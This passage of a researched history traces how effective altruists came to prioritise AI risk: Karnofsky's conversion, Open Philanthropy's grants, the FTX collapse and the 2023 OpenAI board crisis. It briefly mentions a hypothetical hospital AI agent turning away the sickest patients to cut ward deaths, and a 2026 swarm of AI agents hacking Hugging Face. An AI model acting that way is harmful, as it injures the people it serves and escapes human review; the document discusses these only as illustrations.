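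Between 2022 and 2024, effective altruists' rating of AI risk as a cause rose, while their average agreement with longtermism fell slightly. In 2022, 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. One would expect this shift if members had come to think AI was nearer and more dangerous, since they would then need the far future less to justify working on it. But the fall in agreement was tiny, and the members who rated AI risk highest were still more likely to be longtermists.

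### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still advised people on many others. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would put its effort into AGI (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It would keep its old articles online and still list some jobs outside AI, but would do little or no research on those careers.

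80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives mostly practical reasons. The organisation thought AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought there was still time to influence the laws and norms for AGI, because governments and companies had not yet settled them, and that fairly few people were trying. These reasons do not include the size of the future, although the organisation still described its goal as doing the most good "over the long term". It admitted that the shift would leave other causes more neglected and called the decision a bet that might not pay off.

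One critic complained that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring that the analysis of causes was finished. Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome to do good. Bednets are an intermediate outcome too, but it is much easier to check whether they do good than whether the careers 80,000 Hours recommends make an AI catastrophe less likely.

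## The donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Sam Bankman-Fried

In September 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced that he had changed from a sceptic of work on the dangers of AI to an advocate of it. His opinion mattered more than most members' because Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna relied on his advice in giving away a fortune made at Facebook. The couple had started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, after reading Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so they worked with GiveWell on a joint project that became Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky led it and deliberately gave the judgement of a few senior people great weight in its decisions.

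Karnofsky explained his change of mind in a blog post, *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), and in the much longer document behind it, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. There is no better record of people around effective altruism changing a decision-maker's mind about AI. He wrote soon after the events, and readers can check much of what he says about his old views against what he published at the time.

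### Why Karnofsky rejected the argument

Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people he later called "pre-effective-altruists". They read the blog that Yudkowsky shared with Hanson and pointed him to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". Karnofsky enjoyed their company and their way of arguing, but when he tried their ideas on friends, the friends found the ideas crazy, though hard to refute. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject (GiveWell 2010). He didn't think Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was a good place to give money.

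He set out his reasons in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which develops the Google Maps example he had put to Tallinn a year earlier. He distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both use the data they have to calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but a tool then displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. If a hospital asks an AI system to reduce deaths on its wards, a tool might print a plan to turn away the sickest patients, which the manager would see and reject, whereas an agent with the same plan would start turning them away.

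Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating from acting, as they did in existing software. In his view, the institute had simply assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent. If people could build a tool instead, they could use it to help design a safe agent, and the institute's research would be obsolete.

He also thought the institute might make things worse. He imagined that it had built an AI with goals it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

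Some of the institute's supporters replied that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore research on friendly goals, so the remedy was to stop them. His answer looks weaker now, because the companies that sell AI agents also employ many safety researchers.

Karnofsky's other complaints concerned the institute itself. Few impressive people had endorsed its arguments, it had not tested its abilities by producing anything useful, and in 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, over a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its director at the time, read a draft and accepted that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered. Karnofsky also rejected the argument that the goal was so important that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation. He pointed out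 that Yudkowsky rejected it too. But he called preventing human extinction a promising field for donors, so even in 2012 his objections were limited to one organisation and its theory.

### What changed his mind

The experts' silence had impressed Karnofsky most. He assumed that such an important topic must have experts, and that if AI researchers ignored Yudkowsky, they probably knew why he was wrong. His best guess was that they had the tool–agent distinction in mind. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked in machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues had mostly not thought about the problem, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, in which case their silence was little evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. Karnofsky eventually concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

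Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication. He thought it stated more clearly what the institute had been saying for years, and he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher make the point about tools that he had made. Open Philanthropy had begun a short investigation of AI risk in January 2014 and paused it to wait for the Puerto Rico conference. Its representatives' reports from the conference convinced him that researchers were not keeping a strong refutation to themselves. He did not take the conference's open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, and he was right not to, because Tegmark had worded it so vaguely.

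Karnofsky deserves credit for revising his belief when the prediction he had based on it failed. But an argument that nobody has refuted can still be wrong, and Karnofsky himself judged whether the criticisms were any good. His technical reason for changing his mind is stronger. Reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding the results of its actions, seemed to produce agents more easily than tools. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, produces systems whose calculations people can't easily read, whereas his tool was supposed to show the user its reasoning. Both points still hold for the AI that companies sell today.

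He had also become more willing to trust arguments that lack "feedback loops", meaning chances to try something, see how it goes and adjust. In 2007 he thought that people who worked without them rarely achieved much, but reading history changed his view. His colleagues looked through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy and found more impressive ones than he expected, many of them close to the donor's original plan. He was also struck by Jeremy Bentham, who used simple utilitarian reasoning in the decades around 1800 to defend equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the legalisation of homosexual acts.

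Such cases gave Karnofsky a taste for arguments that are simple, have no obvious flaw and make people uncomfortable. He knew that people tend to remember the arguments that proved right, and he tried to allow for that. But Thomas Malthus's 1798 warning that population would always outrun food fits the same description, and farmers have since fed eight billion people. Bentham's record is a reason to investigate an uncomfortable argument, which is mostly what Karnofsky wanted, but it isn't evidence that the argument about AI is correct.

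Karnofsky asked himself whether his friends had influenced him. At the time he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute and knew many effective altruists well. Karnofsky called his social circle "a relatively minor" factor. But people are poor judges of what influences them, and he also said he took effective altruists' arguments about AI seriously partly because he had come to respect them more. He could hardly have separated that respect from his friends' influence.

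He gave the movement much of the credit for noticing the problem early. He was using its name too broadly, because the people who told him about AI in 2007 were mostly rationalists, and he was influenced most by a book by Bostrom and a conference run by Tegmark's institute. Effective altruists gave him a reason to listen. They shared his aim of doing as much good as possible, and most of their favourite causes met his own criteria when he checked. He also found that the ones he respected expected to argue for a chance of at least 1%, and often at least 10%, rather than rely on tiny probabilities.

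Moskovitz and Tuna have published nothing as detailed about their own views. In 2012, while Karnofsky was still a sceptic, Good Ventures led an investment in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build human-like AI. So Moskovitz took the technology seriously early on, but the couple made their large gifts for AI safety only after Karnofsky changed his mind.

### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

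According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Open Philanthropy had given $330 million for work on extreme risks from AI by 2023. Spending was uneven in the early years because a few grants made up much of the total. These included $5.6 million in 2016 for a centre that Russell started at Berkeley, the $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Spending then rose steeply, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

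| Period | Committed to AI safety | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | $330 million in total | Campos and Schiff |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | Coefficient Giving |

The comparison is rough because the figures from 2024 on cover only technical research, security and the training of new people. Even so, the organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in the whole period up to 2023. Its total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and about a third of that went to AI, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

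Research now gets the largest single grants. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, develops ways to prevent an AI system from doing harm even if the system is trying to. It received $36 million in November 2025, and grantmakers have since recommended over $70 million more. In 2026 the funder approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. A much smaller grant, $264,666 from Open Philanthropy, went to Oxford University for a project on protecting AI systems from theft.

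Open Philanthropy also paid to bring people into the field. It funded doctoral scholarships, students who ran AI safety groups at universities, and MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers. It also backed BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It funded policy work at the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security on controlling AI chips and keeping powerful models secure, and helped pay for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and government agencies.

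The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of donors from the summer of 2026, gives a rough measure of how much the field depends on Coefficient Giving. The listed donors gave about $550 million in 2025, roughly 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. They are expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, with Coefficient Giving's share falling to around 56% because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation each plan to give hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money is listed twice because it passes from one funder to another.

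The share also depends on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving estimated that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion for climate work, about 20 times as much as for AI safety. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, of which the $168 million in the table would be only 22% to 37%.

All these estimates leave out governments and companies. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. AI companies also pay their own safety staff. Open Philanthropy was almost the field's only large donor for several years, but many safety researchers today have never needed a grant from it.

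### Coefficient Giving after the change of name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving as it began to advise more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. The couple aim to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, as Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* mentions, and they have been giving faster. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation has given away $7 billion so far, most of it theirs.

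The movement's main funder, Coefficient Giving, still gives heavily to global health. It committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety, and $4.5 billion over the three years to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). It thus splits its money between AI and poverty about as evenly as the movement's members rate the two causes.

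Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that his colleagues took up AI a decade ago as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". The similar argument that Karnofsky refused to accept in 2012 relied on minute probabilities, whereas a low probability could mean a 1% chance of extinction. Berger still shares the movement's aim, but says the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage".

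Coefficient Giving also expects large gifts from people who grew rich at AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and Tallinn already depend heavily on the value of AI. If so, a crash in the AI industry would also reduce funding for AI safety.

### Bankman-Fried earns to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. In its early years, 80,000 Hours promoted the idea by arguing that a graduate who works for a charity usually takes a post that someone nearly as good would have filled. If the same graduate instead goes into finance and donates half of a large salary, the charity can hire several people, and the banker who would otherwise have had the job would probably have given little.

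Sam Bankman-Fried heard this from MacAskill in 2012, when he was a physics student at MIT who wanted to help animals. He took a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, and gave away about half his pay. In 2017 he worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism and then founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, partly with money that wealthy effective altruists lent him. He opened the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and by 2022 he was worth more than $20 billion.

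Effective altruism shaped Sam Bankman-Fried's path more clearly than that of any other very rich donor. Effective altruists suggested his career, and he became interested in AI after meeting them, though in public he talked more about pandemics. After FTX collapsed, he told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. But he was giving away half his salary years before he had a public image to protect.

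### The Future Fund and its prize

Bankman-Fried and his colleagues started the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. They planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps up to $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, with MacAskill as an adviser, so the two largest donors in the field took advice from some of the same people. By the end of June the fund had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments. AI was one of several causes it supported. The fund gave $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, received $6.5 million of FTX money in 2022 and organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

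In September the fund offered prizes for essays that changed its forecasts about AI. It put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The fund thought that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and that humanity would die out or lose most of its potential. An essay that moved the 15% estimate below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

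Such prizes, if they work, cost little compared with what they can save. If a fund is about to spend $300 million on AI safety, and there is a 5% chance that a good critic could show the money would be wasted, hearing from that critic is worth up to $15 million. The offer is also some evidence that the staff held their views sincerely, since people who only want to spread alarm don't usually pay for arguments against it. The weakness was that, for the largest prizes, the staff had to judge whether their own minds had changed.

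Nobody won the contest, because FTX failed seven weeks later. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. The fund's dates already look late compared with Hassabis's most recent forecast.

### The collapse of November 2022

Bankman-Fried had let Alameda use FTX customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw it in early November 2022, about $8 billion was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and 25-year sentence, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid to overturn 25 year prison sentence*.

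Some critics saw the fraud as effective altruism put into practice. Bankman-Fried did take expected-value reasoning to extremes. In a podcast that March, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. He said he would, repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so after ten rounds it is 1.22 worlds, but the chance that any world is left is about one in 840.

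This is the fanaticism that worries Greaves and MacAskill. Most effective altruists would refuse the bet, and MacAskill had warned in print against doing harm for a greater good. Many people have stolen from customers without any theory of ethics, but someone who thinks this way about risk is dangerous to trust with other people's money. *Time* reported in 2023 that colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried years earlier.

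The field lost money immediately. Organisations that had hired staff because they were promised a grant had to find another donor, and some that had already received their grants faced demands to return them. The charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours agreed to pay back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX that year. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply, but paused most of its own new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far the remaining money would go. Other investors bought FTX's stake in Anthropic in 2024, which might otherwise have paid for a lot of research. In *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, Grigera Naón (2026) describes how much the stake had come to be worth to them.

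The financial damage did not last. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed more than twice as much to AI safety as the Future Fund had committed to all its causes together. The movement's reputation has taken longer to recover. Rethink Priorities surveyed members in the winter after FTX's bankruptcy and found that over 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Concern about AI suffered much less. Within seven months of the bankruptcy, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and few of its readers would have connected it with FTX.

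### What the money explains

Many jobs and institutions exist because of the donors' money. Berger told Smith that Redwood Research and similar groups clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right, since no government or customer was asking for such research when Redwood started in 2021. Companies now use this research. In July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI called in Redwood to help analyse the attack.

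Money can also explain some of the attention that AI risk gets. Grants help think tanks publish more reports and put fellows in senators' offices, where they can answer questions that nobody else there understands. This makes officials more likely to hear the argument, but it is much harder to tell how often the grants persuade anyone. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety, but people who apply for a safety programme usually care about safety already. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing alumni with similar applicants whom the programme turned away.

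The grants can't explain why the founders of the leading AI companies began to worry. Legg, Musk and Altman had all described the danger in public before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in August 2015, and the Future Fund came seven years after that. The grants also can't explain why Karnofsky changed his mind, since he had accepted by early 2015 that the risk was real, before he had spent any of Moskovitz's money on it.

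## OpenAI's board, from the 2017 grant to Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's founders were already worried about AI when Open Philanthropy granted the laboratory $30 million over three years in March 2017, but the grant gave an effective altruist, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on its board. In November 2023 two directors with close ties to effective altruism helped dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he was reinstated and both directors had left the board. The episode is the best test of whether effective altruists could steer an AI laboratory from inside.

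### Thirty million dollars and a seat

OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a bigger arrangement, with $10 million a year for general use and a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other director. The grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares in OpenAI. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything the money would pay for.

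Open Philanthropy's staff reasoned that if world-changing AI arrived within 20 years, the organisations building it would have far more influence than those that only studied the risks. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two most likely to build it, and Google already owned DeepMind. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, early study of policy problems and good basic research.

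OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had disagreed about openness, because Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer. By 2017 OpenAI had said publicly that it expected to keep some technologies private, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. Karnofsky deserves little credit for this change, since Ilya Sutskever had conceded the point in an email more than a year before the grant.

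Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy based its high opinion of OpenAI largely on its technical advisers' views, so some of the people vouching for OpenAI may have worked there.

### Whether the seat achieved anything

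Open Philanthropy promised to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders still have very little evidence on this. One member of the movement recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Someone close to the grant said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what any one director changes.

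Karnofsky was reportedly unhappy in 2017 about the plan for a for-profit company, but OpenAI created one in 2019 while he sat on the board. The nonprofit kept formal control of the company and capped investors' returns. Karnofsky may have helped to secure those terms, but nobody has published evidence that he did.

Some effective altruists think the grant did harm by speeding up OpenAI. If each $1 million pays for one experiment with a 1% chance of a result impressive enough to attract big investors, a laboratory with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one such result, and another $30 million raises that to 73%. A defender of the grant replied that OpenAI would have gone to investors sooner without it, and put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at "effectively 0%".

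The defender is clearly right that the grant did not start OpenAI, which was over a year old when it got the money. The grant's effect on OpenAI's speed is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy gave nearly as much as Elon Musk's $38 million, so the grant was important to a young nonprofit. But by 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, more than 400 times the grant, and OpenAI no longer had any financial reason to listen to Open Philanthropy.

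### Six directors

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, an Australian AI policy researcher, succeeded him. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, then joined the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since November 2018.

According to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), both women were also directors of the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the movement's organisations, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. William MacAskill had named McCauley as one of the movement's senior figures. Yet in September 2023 OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists". That was true only if the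 term is limited to people who call themselves effective altruists.

| Director in November 2023 | Other role | Link to effective altruism | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Georgetown think tank | Former Open Philanthropy employee | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Entrepreneur, RAND scientist | Director of Effective Ventures | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of the website Quora | Business ties to Dustin Moskovitz | Yes |
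| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None known, but similar fears about AI | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | None known | No |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None beyond his dealings with Karnofsky | No |

Semafor overstates D'Angelo's connection to the movement when it counts him as a third director with deep ties to it. It does so because he worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sits on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Those are business ties to a donor, and they don't show that D'Angelo took any interest in Moskovitz's philanthropy.

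Three other directors had left earlier in 2023: LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. Their departures cut the board from nine members to six and the majority needed to dismiss Altman from five votes to four. The two directors with clear EA ties therefore needed the votes of both D'Angelo and Sutskever. Lawyers in Musk's suit against OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

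### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed their decision on Thursday 16 November, as The Verge (2026) reports. They had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to stop them if he found out.

On Friday 17 November they dismissed him and removed Brockman from the board. In their announcement they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day, and several senior researchers followed.

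OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. According to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), Toner later said that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic to pressure her.

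Over the weekend the directors also spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both companies. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Meanwhile, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. "Sam this is very bad," she answered. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes the exchange, which jurors later saw.

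On Sunday evening the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That summer Shear had said the chance of AI causing a catastrophe might be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and in September he had called for slower development. His connections were mostly with the rationalists. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

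On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

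Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return, replacing Shear, who had been in charge for about two days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The new board promised a review.

With Altman and Brockman off the board, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the four remaining seats, so they still had the legal power to refuse to give way after Sutskever changed sides. But if they had refused, they would have been left running a company with hardly any staff.

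Toner said in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (The TED AI Show, 2024) that employees had heard they must choose between Altman's immediate return and the company's ruin. She said some were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, others cared about their colleagues and their work, and some feared Altman would retaliate against critics. She has an interest in this explanation, since it makes the letter look less like a judgment on her decision. But the share sale was real, and employees stood to lose if the company collapsed.

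### The case that ideology drove the dismissal

Many observers immediately blamed effective altruism. On the Monday after Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) compared the crisis with the collapse of FTX, but said OpenAI's case was "more complicated". OpenAI's lawyer later questioned Sutskever about the personal ties linking Toner, through Karnofsky, to the Amodeis at Anthropic.

Most of these ties were at least two years old by November 2023, so they do not explain why the board acted then. They also don't explain Sutskever's vote, since he seems unlikely to have joined a faction of Toner's. He knew only vaguely about her connection with Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, which he considered "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board.

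The talks with Anthropic are more suspicious, because a plot by effective altruists might well have ended in such a merger. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner publicly disputed his memory of who had supported a merger and said that she did not make the call with Anthropic happen, according to Marketing AI Institute. Both agree that the board spoke to Anthropic, but nobody has produced evidence that anyone planned a merger before the dismissal. By the weekend the directors were facing a mass resignation and had an obvious reason to look for help.

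Toner's remark about destroying the company also sounds less strange in light of OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, which commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. The founders had therefore accepted that the mission could matter more than the company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, although he was sure they did not apply in November 2023. Still, a director who thinks AI might kill everyone will find it much easier to say such a thing than one who thinks of OpenAI as a software business.

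### The case that the directors had stopped believing Altman

The directors said they dismissed Altman because they could no longer rely on what he told them. Toner gave several examples on The TED AI Show. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures and, after her paper came out, had lied to other directors to get her removed from the board.

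Some of these examples are weaker than they sound. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that nobody expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and quotes a comment that its underlying model had been available for months. Not telling the board about the release would be misconduct only if the board had asked to hear about such releases. But Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She was not a neutral witness, because she is close to Musk, who was suing Altman. She had no known ties to effective altruism, though, and had sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal.

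Complaints from Altman's own executives seem to have mattered more. By Toner's account, two of them told the directors in October 2023 that they couldn't trust him, and used the phrase "psychological abuse". Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in a disappearing email.

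Murati testified at the 2026 trial that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

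These witnesses were less independent than their number suggests. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He repeated without checking her claim, which she had heard from another executive, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He also didn't speak to several of the people whose experiences he described. Asked about this two years later, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Murati, whose complaints had done much to start the board's process, testified that it could not be trusted. The directors may well have been right about Altman, but they checked very little before dismissing him.

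### What the law firm found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because it lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the board had acted hastily and had not given him a chance to respond.

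Outsiders cannot check these conclusions because OpenAI did not publish the full report. Zilis testified that this worried her more than anything else about the affair. The new directors had a reason to clear Altman, since they owed their seats to the deal that brought him back. But the summary also stated that the old board's announcement had given its reasons accurately, and the new directors had no such reason to clear Altman's opponents. The review therefore supports Toner's and Shear's accounts that the old directors were not secretly trying to slow AI down.

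Altman's lack of candour explains his dismissal better than ideology, but fear of AI probably made the directors less willing to put up with him. Directors of an ordinary software company might tolerate an evasive chief executive who keeps multiplying its value. These four thought they were overseeing a technology that could be catastrophic, and some of the information they distrusted concerned safety. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever's vote suggests that people who weren't effective altruists could reason this way too.

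Effective altruism influenced the outcome more clearly through the board seat itself. Toner held the seat that Karnofsky had obtained with the grant, and without her vote the board would not have had a majority to dismiss Altman. If OpenAI had given that seat to another investor or executive in 2017, Altman would probably have kept his job through the autumn of 2023 without a crisis.

### After the dismissal

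The affair was a second disaster for effective altruists, a year after the collapse of FTX. Investors who had ignored OpenAI's unusual structure now blamed the movement for endangering their money. Semafor's reporter wrote that the movement's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", and saw the same distrust of outside expertise as in Bankman-Fried's circle. The criticism of the directors' methods was fair even if they had acted for the reasons they gave, because they had prepared no public case against Altman and had not secured the support of the staff or Microsoft.

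Some members of the movement were just as critical. A contributor to the *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* complained that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility without good reason to trust him, had mostly refrained from criticising him, and had then attacked him without warning. Others thought the directors had been in a weak position and had done about as well as anyone could.

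No one with known ties to effective altruism remained on the board. In March 2024 OpenAI added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and two business executives, and Altman regained his seat. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. During 2024 OpenAI dissolved both her team, which prepared for AGI, and the one that worked on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI had been turning into a product company for years, so the failed dismissal does not explain all of these changes, but the people most likely to object to them had lost their board seats.

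During the crisis, Jaan Tallinn, who had put millions into AI safety groups and AI companies, told Semafor that it "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make his employees stay or prevent Microsoft from hiring them all. A law that applied to every developer would have bound Altman at Microsoft as much as at OpenAI.

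## Anthropic and the Amodeis

Anthropic, which OpenAI's directors briefly hoped to merge with, has more ties to effective altruism than any other large AI developer. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded it in 2021. Both siblings say they are not effective altruists. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a prospectus that warned of existential risk. By then, some of its old allies in AI safety saw it as a threat.

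### A physics student chooses a charity

Dario Amodei came across GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog, while he was a graduate student at Princeton. Two years later, GiveWell invited him to explain on its blog how he had decided where to give $10,000. In *My donation for 2009*, Amodei (2010) wrote that he had narrowed the choice to VillageReach, which improves the delivery of childhood vaccines, and Stop TB, which helps governments pay for tuberculosis treatment.

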